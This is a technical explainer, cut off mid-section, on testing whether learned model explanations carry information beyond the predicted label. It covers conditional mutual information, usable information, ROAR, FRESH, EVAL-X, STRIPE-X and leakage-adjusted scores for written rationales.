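# Testing whether a learned explanation says more than the predicted label: shuffle controls, feature regression and linear probes

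## What an explanation can add to a prediction

Many machine-learning models produce an explanation along with each prediction. A bank's model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" might also output a sentence about the refusal, a selection of the entries in the application, a set of concepts such as "unstable income", or a vector of numbers for another program to read. An explanation is learned if developers have trained the model to produce it, or if they offer one of the model's internal vectors as the explanation. A learned explanation can fail by only restating the prediction, as when the model outputs "refuse" and explains that "this application does not meet our lending standard". This failure is easy to miss because the sentence has the form of a reason, but a reader can learn nothing from it except the verdict.

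An explanation can restate a decision without giving a reason for it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation on credit refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, entitles applicants to specific reasons and treats a statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as insufficient. Language models also produce such empty explanations, which *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls vacuous rationales. For example, if a model is asked where mushrooms keep fresh and answers "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

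### The question in symbols

X is the input, here the loan application, and Ŷ is the predicted label, the class that the model outputs. Ŷ may differ from the true class. If the model refuses a creditworthy applicant, Ŷ is "refuse", and the explanation has to account for that decision. E is the explanation, and a reader is a model or person that receives E and must use it to answer a question.

Information theory supplies a measure of what E adds. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811, and a two-headed coin has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Ŷ) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Ŷ. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other, I(X; Ŷ) = H(X) − H(X | Ŷ). Conditional mutual information is the same kind of drop for someone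 who starts out knowing the label:

I(E; X | Ŷ) = H(X | Ŷ) − H(X | Ŷ, E)

I(E; X | Ŷ) measures how much knowing the explanation E reduces uncertainty about the input X once the predicted label Ŷ is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when E and X are independent among cases that share a predicted label. Testing whether a learned explanation adds information about the input beyond the label therefore means testing whether I(E; X | Ŷ) is above zero.

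A label copy is an explanation that adds no information about the input beyond the predicted label. Its content depends only on that label, though its style may vary in ways unrelated to the input. If two applicants were both refused, a reader would lose no information if their label copies were swapped at random.

### An example with two bits

Suppose the application contains two relevant facts. Let a be 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and let b be 1 if the applicant's debts exceed a set limit, with each 0 otherwise. The two are independent, and each is 1 for half of all applicants. The model refuses anyone for whom at least one is 1, so its prediction is Ŷ = a OR b, where 1 means refusal.

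Explanation 1 only restates the predicted label Ŷ, using a phrase picked at random from a list for each verdict, such as "refused", "unsuccessful on this occasion" or "below our threshold". Explanation 2 reports *a*.

A reader who sees only the label can already guess flag a fairly well. An approval means both flags are 0. A refusal leaves three equally likely combinations, and a is 1 in two of them, so the best guess is 1.

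| a | b | Ŷ | Best guess of a from Ŷ alone | Would changing a change Ŷ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (approve) | 0, right | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (refuse) | 1, wrong | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (refuse) | 1, right | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (refuse) | 1, right | no |

The guess is right in three cases out of four, an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a reader with no information. So if readers given Explanation 1 name a correctly 75% of the time, the experimenter has no evidence that the explanation contains anything beyond the label. Such evidence would require an accuracy above 0.75.

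An approval leaves no uncertainty about a. A refusal leaves odds of two to one, or 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Refusals make up three quarters of all cases, so H(a | Ŷ) = 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. The label removes 0.311 of the original 1 bit, and Explanation 2 supplies the remaining 0.689.

Because the model computes Ŷ from X, the information that any explanation carries about the input splits into two parts:

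I(E; X) = I(E; Ŷ) + I(E; X | Ŷ)

The split is 0.811 + 0 bits for Explanation 1 and 0.311 + 0.689 bits for Explanation 2. Someone who measured only how much information each explanation carries about the input would see a modest difference, 0.811 bits against 1 bit, and miss that Explanation 1 only copies the label.

### Four things an explanation might carry

Beyond the predicted label, an explanation may add style, the model's confidence, facts about the input that did not affect the decision, or facts that did. Most people who ask for an explanation want only the facts that affected the decision, but I(E; X | Ŷ), the information the explanation carries about the input once the label is known, includes everything on this list except style.

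Style is variation unrelated to the input. A model may phrase a refusal in a thousand ways, or a vector may vary in fifty dimensions, and the measure can still be zero. Conversely, an explanation that looks formulaic can add information to the label, so nobody can identify a label copy just by looking at it. If the model wrote "unfortunately" exactly when a is 1, that word alone would reveal the value of a.

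Confidence, by contrast, does depend on the input. Suppose the model counts flags and refuses at one or more. An explanation that distinguishes "narrowly refused" (one flag) from "clearly refused" (two) then carries 0.689 bits beyond the label, the same as Explanation 2. Yet it does not identify which flag caused a narrow refusal, and a reader who uses it to guess the value of a is still right only 75% of the time.

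Facts that played no part in the decision can score even higher. Suppose the form includes a third fair bit, c, which records whether the applicant applied online. It is independent of a and b, and the model's rule doesn't use it. An explanation that reports c carries a full bit of information beyond the label. Internal vectors seem especially likely to hold such facts. Kleinman et al. (2021), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, found that networks represent meaningful but irrelevant information about their inputs early in training and discard it later.

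| What the explanation reports | Bits about the input | Shared with the label | Beyond the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ in varied wording (Explanation 1) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| a (Explanation 2) | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| Number of flags, a + b | 1.500 | 0.811 | 0.689 |
| Both a and b | 2.000 | 0.811 | 1.189 |
| c, which the rule leaves out | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

A refused applicant usually wants to know the facts on which the decision depended, and the American rule requires lenders to give them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If an application passes the automatic score and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons have to come from the officer's review. A true statement about the applicant's score would add information to the verdict, but it would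 not be the reason for it. Under the commentary, a lender whose system scored the age of the applicant's car must disclose that factor, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear.

Even a high value of I(E; X | Ŷ) cannot establish this kind of dependence. The quantity depends only on the inputs, labels and explanations, so it is the same for two models that agree on every case but work differently inside. It also reflects correlations between inputs. If people who miss payments tend to apply online, a report of c carries information about a, even though the model does not use c. Explanation 2 does report an input that the rule uses, but the last column of the first table shows that changing a would change the decision in only two of the four cases. For an applicant with a = 0 and b = 1, "no missed payments" is true and relevant but did not cause the refusal. To show dependence, someone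 has to change the fact, or the model's internal record of it, and check whether the output changes.

The measure also assumes that the reader does not have the input. A loan applicant knows the input but not the decision rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study recipients in this position in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the decision functions the recipient considers possible, keep those that give the observed prediction for the input, and ask whether the explanation rules out any more of them. They call an explanation informative if it also reduces the ways in which the remaining functions could label other cases.

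Suppose an applicant has both flags and thinks four rules are possible: refuse on either flag, refuse only on both, refuse on a alone, or refuse on b alone. All four lead to a refusal here, so the verdict doesn't rule any of them out. A list of the flags whose removal would by itself reverse the decision would identify the rule, because it would be empty under the first rule, contain both flags under the second, only a under the third, and only b under the fourth. The applicant would learn which rule was used without learning anything about X. This works because there are only four candidates. Günther and colleagues prove that when the candidates are all differentiable functions, an explanation that gives the gradient (how steeply the output changes with each input) is not informative.

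### What a real reader can extract

I(E; X | Ŷ) measures the information available to an ideal reader with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the probabilities, but the readers used in tests are limited in both. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but an analyst who cannot break it learns almost nothing.

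Their remedy is to name the readers in advance. Let V be a family of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. The V-entropy H_V(X | E) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, that any member of V achieves when it sees E. Usable information is the improvement over the best that V can do without E. The family must satisfy one condition, that its members are always free to ignore what they see, which guarantees that extra information never hurts. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to cases where the reader already holds a baseline. With the predicted label as the baseline it becomes

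I_V(E → X | Ŷ) = H_V(X | Ŷ) − H_V(X | Ŷ, E)

In practice, the experimenter tries to recover some property of the input, such as a, rather than all of X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical target, with errors of fixed variance, usable information reduces to R² scaled by the variance of the target. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. For example, deciphering a message makes much more of its information usable.

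A scrambled version of Explanation 2 shows how much information a linear classifier can miss. It gives two bits for each applicant. The first is a fair coin toss, k. The second equals a if k is 0 and the opposite of a if k is 1. The two bits differ exactly when a is 1, so a reader who can compare them always recovers a, and with it all 0.689 bits beyond the label. A linear classifier gets 0 bits from them, because it can only add up weighted inputs and each bit on its own is unrelated to a.

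Internal vectors give a further reason to prefer the usable quantity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, observe that a network such as the language model BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different vectors. In principle, the sentence could be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information as the sentence does. The same is true of a loan model whose hidden vector differs for every application. I(E; X | Ŷ) is then as large as it can be, and there is no point in testing whether it exceeds zero. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a representation that assigns each sentence a serial number. Nobody would want to use it, yet it has the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors.

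A trained reader may also fall short of the best member of its family, because it learns from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues show that its error in bits can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so its success gives a lower bound on the information present. Their estimates for Turkish text show such a shortfall. A BERT vector identifies the word it stands for, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone, but the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than the estimate for simple word vectors that don't depend on the sentence.

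Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a reader names *a* on new cases clearly more often than 75% of the time, the explanation carries something beyond the label. If it does not, the result applies only to that reader, and a better one might still succeed. Success should be judged against a well-trained label-only reader, because even a copy of the label would look useful next to a poorly trained one. When there are only a few possible labels, the experimenter can work out the best label-only guess by counting.

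### Four views of what counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about what would show that an explanation is more than the label reworded. Some hold that a good explanation lets a reader recover the model's prediction, but *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad rationale can score very high on such a test by restating the label. Chen and colleagues hold that the explanation must add something for a reader who already has the label. Others train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect specific content in the explanation or the internal vector. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control, such as the same probe's score on randomly assigned labels. A fourth group accepts only intervention, which means changing what the model holds inside and checking whether its prediction changes too.

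## The view that a good explanation lets you recover the prediction

If a bank's model refuses an application and highlights two entries on the form as its explanation, someone who reads only those entries should be able to tell that the model refused. If they can't, the refusal depended on something else on the form that the explanation leaves out. This is the main argument for scoring an explanation by how well a reader can recover the prediction from it.

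Such a score also needs no human judgement. People can judge an explanation only when they know which inputs matter, and often nobody knows. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that predicts diabetes from an electrocardiogram, even though practitioners don't yet know which parts of the signal indicate the disease.

Most of this work concerns explanations that select part of the input, such as some pixels of an image or some words of a review. Let S be the set of selected inputs, x_S their values, and y the label to be explained. Ideally, S is small and P(y | x_S) = P(y | x), so the selected values predict the label as well as the whole input does. Many experiments take y to be the true class. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, note that to explain a model rather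 than the data, one should draw y from the model's output, which makes y the predicted label. The scores work the same way in both cases.

### Three ways to score a selection

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to score attribution methods, which give each input a number for its importance to the output. The experimenter ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy on the altered test images falls sharply, the method found the pixels that mattered.

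Retraining takes a lot of compute, but the results are misleading without it. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the original network's unfamiliarity with damaged images, not from lost information.

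FRESH keeps the selected inputs and discards the rest. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed it for text, and it has three steps:

1. A first model learns to classify whole documents, and its attention weights or gradients supply an importance score for each word.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, for instance the top 20%.
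3. A separate classifier trains on the kept words alone, and its accuracy on new snippets is the score.

Jain and colleagues call the snippets faithful by construction because the final classifier receives only them. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used FRESH to compare attribution methods on Yelp reviews. A classifier given only the words picked by DeepLift, one of these methods, scored 97.1, while a classifier given the full text scored 96.9.

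*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces EVAL-X, which trains a scoring model before using any explanations. In each training case, every input is masked independently with probability 1/2, and the model learns to predict y from the remaining inputs. Because the masking doesn't depend on the case, the pattern of masked positions carries no information about the label, and the model can learn only from the values. With enough data and capacity, it approximates P(y | x_S) for every subset S of the inputs. The experimenter then gives the model the inputs that an explanation method selected and records the probability it assigns to the label.

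### How a label copy wins

ROAR and FRESH train their scoring models on the explanations themselves, so those models can learn any code an explanation method uses. Suppose the bank's form has two boxes that are always blank, and the model highlights the left one on every refusal and the right one on every approval. If a classifier trained on the highlighted forms can tell which box it received, it would recover the decision every time. FRESH would then give the explanation a perfect score, even though the highlighting only copies the label.

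Trained systems do find such codes. L2X trains a selector, which picks inputs, together with a predictor, which classifies from them. Jethani and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and let it select one pixel per image. The predictor still classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot separate ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed on the answer through the pixel's location. Puli and colleagues describe such a selection as a black background pixel that predicts the digit more than 90% of the time. When EVAL-X evaluated L2X's selections, accuracy dropped to 11.4%, about what guessing would give.

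The training objective itself rewards this outcome. Jethani and colleagues consider a selector and predictor trained jointly, with a penalty that grows with the number of features selected. They prove that if the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the selector can signal each of the ten digits by choosing a different pixel.

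Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, so that the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector. On MNIST, its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% when measured with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57.

### When the choice of inputs gives the label away

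Puli and colleagues turn this failure into a definition. An explanation consists of a choice, S, and the values x_S. Let Z_S be 1 if the method selects exactly S for a given case, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for selections and values that occur with positive probability,

P(y | x_S, Z_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S)

A method is encoding when knowing which inputs it selected, S, helps to predict the label even for someone who already knows the values of those inputs. This can happen only if the selection depends on something outside S that helps to predict the label. A method that always selects the same inputs is never encoding, because its selection gives no information about the label.

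In position-based encoding, the location of the selected input indicates the label, as with the MNIST pixel. Puli and colleagues also imagine a method for explaining diagnoses that selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is. Neither feature bears on the diagnosis, but a reader who knows the selection rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is selected.

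Prediction-based encoding is harder to spot because the selected input looks relevant. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method can use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then select "terrible" because that word on its own is a stronger sign of a bad review. A reader who sees only "terrible" can recover the correct label, even though the word describes the reviewer's day and not the movie.

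In marginal encoding, an explanation leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Cardiac imaging is more useful if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray is more useful if it is normal. A method that selects the more useful image but never the troponin value omits the reason that image was useful.

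The explanation in the last example does more than copy the label, because a reader who receives the X-ray learns a great deal about the patient beyond the predicted label. So an encoding explanation may be informative and still hide part of what drove the prediction.

### An example with three bits

Puli and colleagues study marginal encoding with an example small enough to work out by hand. The input is three fair coin tosses, a, b and c (unrelated to the loan flags used earlier). If c is 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, y equals b with probability 0.9. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

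Suppose the explanation shows that a is 1. A reader who knows that the method selected a can infer that c is 1, so y is 1 with probability 0.9. A reader who knows only the value of a has to average over two cases. Half the time, c is 1 and the probability is 0.9. The other half, y follows b, which is unknown, so the probability is 0.5 and the average over both cases is 0.7.

| What the reader knows | Probability that y = 1 |
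|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the method selected a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the method did not select a | 0.5 |

The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 comes entirely from the choice, so the explanation is encoding.

FRESH does not register the problem. A classifier trained on the selected bit learns that y usually equals it and is right 90% of the time, which is also the best anyone can do with all three bits. ROAR misses it too. Once the selected bit is gone, the other two say nothing about y, accuracy falls to 50%, and the explanation gets the best possible score. (Puli and colleagues analyse FRESH as a score of what remains after the snippet has gone, which is closer to ROAR. The explanation scores perfectly on either version.)

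EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better and a blind guess scores −0.69. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, worse than the −0.33 achievable by reading all three bits. The next table compares the encoding explanation with three that are not encoding. The last column shows a fourth score, STRIPE-X, which is explained later.

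| Selection | Encoding? | Accuracy from selected bits | Accuracy from the rest | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | no | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that c points to | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

### Weak and strong detection

A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. As the table shows, ROAR and FRESH fail even the weak test, since the encoding explanation ties for the best score on both.

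Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X passes the weak test. An explanation reaches the maximum score only if its selected values predict the label as well as the whole input does. The method's choice of values is a function of the input, so knowing that choice cannot then improve the prediction.

But EVAL-X fails the strong test, because the encoding explanation scores higher than both "always a" and "always c". This matters in practice because people usually want short explanations. If the explanation can show only one bit, an encoding explanation gets the best available score, −0.44. Maximising EVAL-X to choose a one-bit explanation could therefore select one that hides c.

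STRIPE-X repairs this by subtracting a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, where φ is the average of I(Z_S; y | x_S)

The penalty term φ measures how much the choice reveals about the label once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. To estimate it, the experimenter trains a classifier to guess from the values whether the method selected S, both with and without the label as an extra clue. If the label improves the guess, the choice and the label are linked. (Permutation tests of conditional independence look for the same kind of link.)

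The proof of strong detection relies on the fact that a non-encoding explanation never scores below −H(y), the score for guessing from the overall frequency of each label. With a large enough α, the penalty pushes an encoding explanation below that score. In the three-bit example, φ is 0.102 and any α above about 2.5 is enough.

However, α has to be larger when the dependence between choice and label is weaker, so no fixed value detects every weak dependence. If α is very large, a small error in estimating φ can make a sound explanation score poorly. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout.

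### Results on simulations, images and film reviews

In simulations with five inputs, one input determined which of the others the label depended on. ROAR could not distinguish the marginal explanation from one that showed all the inputs. EVAL-X scored the marginal explanation at about −0.4, higher than a constant, non-encoding explanation at about −0.6. STRIPE-X scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal explanations below the floor of −0.69.

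A test with photographs gave a similar result. Puli and colleagues built images from two colour patches and two pictures of cats or dogs, and the colour determined which picture supplied the label. An explanation that always showed the same picture scored −0.61 on both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X. A marginal explanation, which showed the right picture but not the colour, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X and −0.87 on STRIPE-X.

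They also ran REAL-X on these images and let it select one of the four patches. Its selections matched the marginal explanation on the whole dataset. Training on random masks had prevented arbitrary codes such as the MNIST pixel, but it did not stop REAL-X from leaving out the colour.

One test of a language model's explanations used 10,000 generated short reviews of the form "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. A second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or reversed them. Llama 3 was asked to judge the sentiment towards the film and list the words it based its judgement on. The STRIPE-X score, computed on the five most common selections, was −2.78, far below the floor. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

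The instructions were to include all the words it looked at but also to use as few words as possible, so it may have left words out partly to be brief. A user who assumed the list was complete would still wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered.

### Attributions computed for a chosen class

The values in an explanation can also give away the label. Widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, compute importance for a particular class, such as how much each entry supported a refusal, so the scores differ from class to class. Jethani and colleagues prove in *Don't be fooled* that this dependence can leak the class the user asked about.

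If the user asks about the true class, the method ranks evidence for that class highly and evidence against it low, so selecting only the top-ranked inputs drops the contrary evidence. The selected inputs can then predict the true class better than the whole input does. In one illustration, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on a discharge note that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

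EVAL-X does not prevent this, because the selected values themselves inflate the prediction. The proof already assumes a perfect evaluator of the kind that EVAL-X is designed to train.

Asking about the predicted class removes part of the problem. The model computes its prediction from the input, so the selection depends on the input alone, and Jethani and colleagues prove that no such selection can do better than the full input on average. The selection can still mislead in individual cases. The paper describes a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The predicted risk of death is 52%, but the highlights mainly contain evidence for death, and the clinician misses facts that should have affected the patient's care. The paper instead favors selections that preserve the probabilities of all the classes, so that the highlights in this example would still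 indicate a risk of about 52%.

### Selecting inputs without leakage

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) looked for a way to rule out leakage in advance. They distinguished label leakage, in which the choice of inputs reveals something about the label, from feature leakage, in which the choice reveals something about the inputs left out.

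Their example has two independent bits, and the label is their sum. The explanation shows the first bit if both are 1, the second bit if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. On average, the explanation hides 62.5% of the bits, yet a reader who knows the rule can always reconstruct both bits and the label. For instance, if the explanation shows only the second bit and its value is 0, the first bit must be 1.

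Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of selecting a set depends only on the values in that set. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition by revealing inputs in rounds. In each round it either stops or reveals more inputs, based only on the values already revealed, and it can never hide an input again. The first round works the same way for every case because no values have been revealed yet.

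In the three-bit example, SUWR could reveal c first and then either a or b, as in the top row of the table. If it could reveal only one bit, it would have to choose that bit without using any of the input values, so the encoding explanation would be impossible. The drawback is that the explanation has to include every input the selector used.

This condition is stricter than the definition that Puli and colleagues use. Suppose a method chooses between two inputs based on a third that is unrelated to the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues count this as feature leakage because the choice reveals the third input. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, the explanation is not encoding, because the choice gives no information about the label.

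### Why ROAR found good methods worse than chance

ROAR can also make good explanations look poor, the reverse of the failures described so far. Hooker and colleagues found that three common attribution methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) identified important pixels no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this result to the sign of the attributions.

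A negative attribution means that an input counts against the class. ROAR removes the inputs with the highest attributions first, so strongly negative inputs stay in the image. Suppose that photographs of both kites and parachutes show bright fabric, which is stronger evidence for a parachute. ROAR removes the fabric from parachute photographs, where it ranks near the top, but leaves it in kite photographs, where it counts against "kite". Bright fabric then appears only in kite photographs, and a retrained network can use it to identify them. Cai and colleagues prove that the remaining inputs become more informative about the class in this way.

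The attributions therefore leak the class again, this time through what remains of the input after ROAR removes features. ROAR treats high accuracy after removal as a sign of a bad explanation, so the leak counts against the attribution method.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking inputs by the absolute value of their attributions, or keeping the top-ranked inputs and removing the rest. To save computation, they briefly adjust the network's final layer instead of fully retraining the network, which they say is about 100 times faster. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three gradient-based methods they tested again scored below random selection under ROAR on three small image datasets. When they kept the top-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets.

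Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation because theory favours Integrated Gradients, but agreement with expectations is limited evidence that a score is right. In their own tests on SwinT, a transformer network for images, Integrated Gradients unexpectedly did barely better than random selection, while a smoothed version of it did well. Sign may also not be ROAR's only weakness, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are.

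The repair also does not address encoding. A network retrained on selected pixels can learn what their positions mean, as L2X's predictor did when it reached 96.0% from one pixel. Adjusting only the final layer might make such a code harder to learn, but Cai and colleagues do not prove this.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of predictive scores can answer that weak detection is enough if experimenters can find the explanation with the best score. Puli and colleagues themselves describe searching for the explanation that maximises EVAL-X, which the theorem guarantees is not encoding. Experimenters can also check whether the search has succeeded by comparing the explanation's score with that of a model that receives the whole input. In the three-bit example, allowing two bits instead of one is enough to reach the maximum score, −0.33. The explanation then selects c and the bit it points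 to, and leaves out nothing relevant to the label.

The reply is correct when its condition holds, but the condition is hard to meet. Showing the whole input always achieves the maximum, but it is difficult to do so with an explanation short enough to be useful. REAL-X's MNIST selections reached 86.7% under EVAL-X, compared with 97.8% for a model given every pixel, and the guarantee does not apply with a gap that large.

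If the experimenter records accuracy instead of log-probability, EVAL-X no longer detects the encoding explanation in the three-bit example. The evaluator gives the right answer only 70% confidence but still picks it 90% of the time, which is the maximum possible accuracy. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also matched the best possible accuracy.

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator has learned the correct probabilities. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator wrongly treats one irrelevant input as proof that y is 1 and another as proof that y is 0. A method that selects the first input when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 then gets a perfect score.

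Finally, EVAL-X works only for explanations that select part of the input. Its evaluator trains on randomly masked inputs, so it learns how well the visible values predict the label when the selection itself carries no information about it. A learned vector or a written sentence is not a subset of the input, so random masking provides no comparable baseline. Puli and colleagues leave written rationales, which can also leak the label, to future work.

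## The view that an explanation must add something once the label is known

An explanation that only restates a refusal gets a perfect score on a test of whether a reader can recover the prediction. Chen and colleagues think it should get zero, because it adds nothing for someone who already knows the label. Researchers have developed this idea into a formal definition for models that classify rows of a table and a series of scores for written explanations.

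### What an explanation can rule out

Günther and colleagues supply the definition, which formalises their question of what an explanation rules out. Let F be the class of decision functions that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees of a given depth, f the model's own function and x₀ the input. The definition compares the functions that fit the prediction with those that also fit the explanation E:

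F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

An explanation is trivial if the two sets are equal. An explanation that returns only the prediction f(x₀) is perfectly faithful to the model but always trivial, because every function in F_predict would produce the same explanation.

An explanation that rules out even one function is non-trivial, though that may be worth very little. A decision tree applies a series of thresholds and gives the same output to all inputs that land in the same region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A recipient who learns that the gradient at x₀ is zero can exclude only the trees with a threshold running exactly through x₀. The remaining trees can still label any other cases in all the ways that were possible before. Günther and colleagues therefore set a higher bar. An explanation is informative if, for a random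 sample S of cases,

P(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

where "F on S" means the set of output patterns that the functions in F can produce on the sample. Several popular methods fail this test when F is a rich class and pass it when F is a simple one.

| Method | What it reports | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with each input | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and cannot change too fast |
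| SHAP | The share of the output credited to each input | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | A rule that the case satisfies, and the share of cases under the rule that get the same label | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | Trees up to a fixed depth; any tree, if the share is 100% |
| Counterfactual | Some case that gets the other label | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
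| Nearest counterfactual | The closest case that gets the other label | None of the classes above | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The negative results hold because a flexible function can change within a tiny region. For gradients, the proof takes any function that fits the prediction and changes it near x₀ to give it the required gradient, without altering its output on the sampled cases. More explanations don't help, because the function can be changed separately near each explained point. The last row of the table is less reassuring in practice, because software searches for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest.

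A bank could make its explanations informative by telling applicants how simple the model is, for example that it is a tree with at most three levels. The definition counts only functions that the recipient can rule out with certainty, so someone who considers jagged functions unlikely might still learn something from a gradient that fails it. An explanation can also meet the definition even if it constrains the function only in a very small neighbourhood of x₀. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient, and they leave text to future work.

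### Four scores for written explanations

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed four scores for written explanations, or rationales. Each compares a trained language model's predictions with and without the rationale.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, began with simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict what a model will output. Write [ŷ | x, e] for 1 if the reader names the predicted label correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. The gain from an explanation is then [ŷ | x, e] − [ŷ | x], which is −1, 0 or 1. An explanation leaks if the reader can name the label from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the gain within each group and gives the groups equal weight:

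LAS = ½ × (mean gain among leaking explanations + mean gain among the rest)

Averaging the two groups equally prevents the larger one, usually the leaking group, from dominating. But an explanation that just copies the label still doesn't score zero. If the reader can guess 60% of decisions from the applications alone, copies raise that to 100%, a gain of 40 points in the leaking group. If every explanation leaks, the other group is empty and LAS is undefined.

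Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a simpler score, rationale quality or RQ. It is the same gain, without the grouping and with the true class y* in place of the predicted label:

RQ = mean of ([y* | x, e] − [y* | x])

The score uses the true class instead of the model's prediction because adding noise to the inputs often made the predictions too garbled to simulate. A rationale that accurately supports a wrong prediction can therefore lower the score. One author rated 60 cases from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

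Chen and colleagues' score, REV, compares the rationale r with a bare restatement b, a sentence that joins the question and the answer:

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

REV trains one reader on restatements and another on restatements plus rationales. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it points to some other answer. The design is odd because the restatement already contains the label, so a perfect reader would extract it every time and no rationale could score above zero. REV therefore works only to the extent that its reader fails to identify the label in the restatement.

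*RORA* drops the restatement and tries to make the reader ignore leaks:

RORA = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R without its leaking words)

Here H_V is the prediction error of the best reader in a family V, as defined earlier for usable information. The calculation has four steps:

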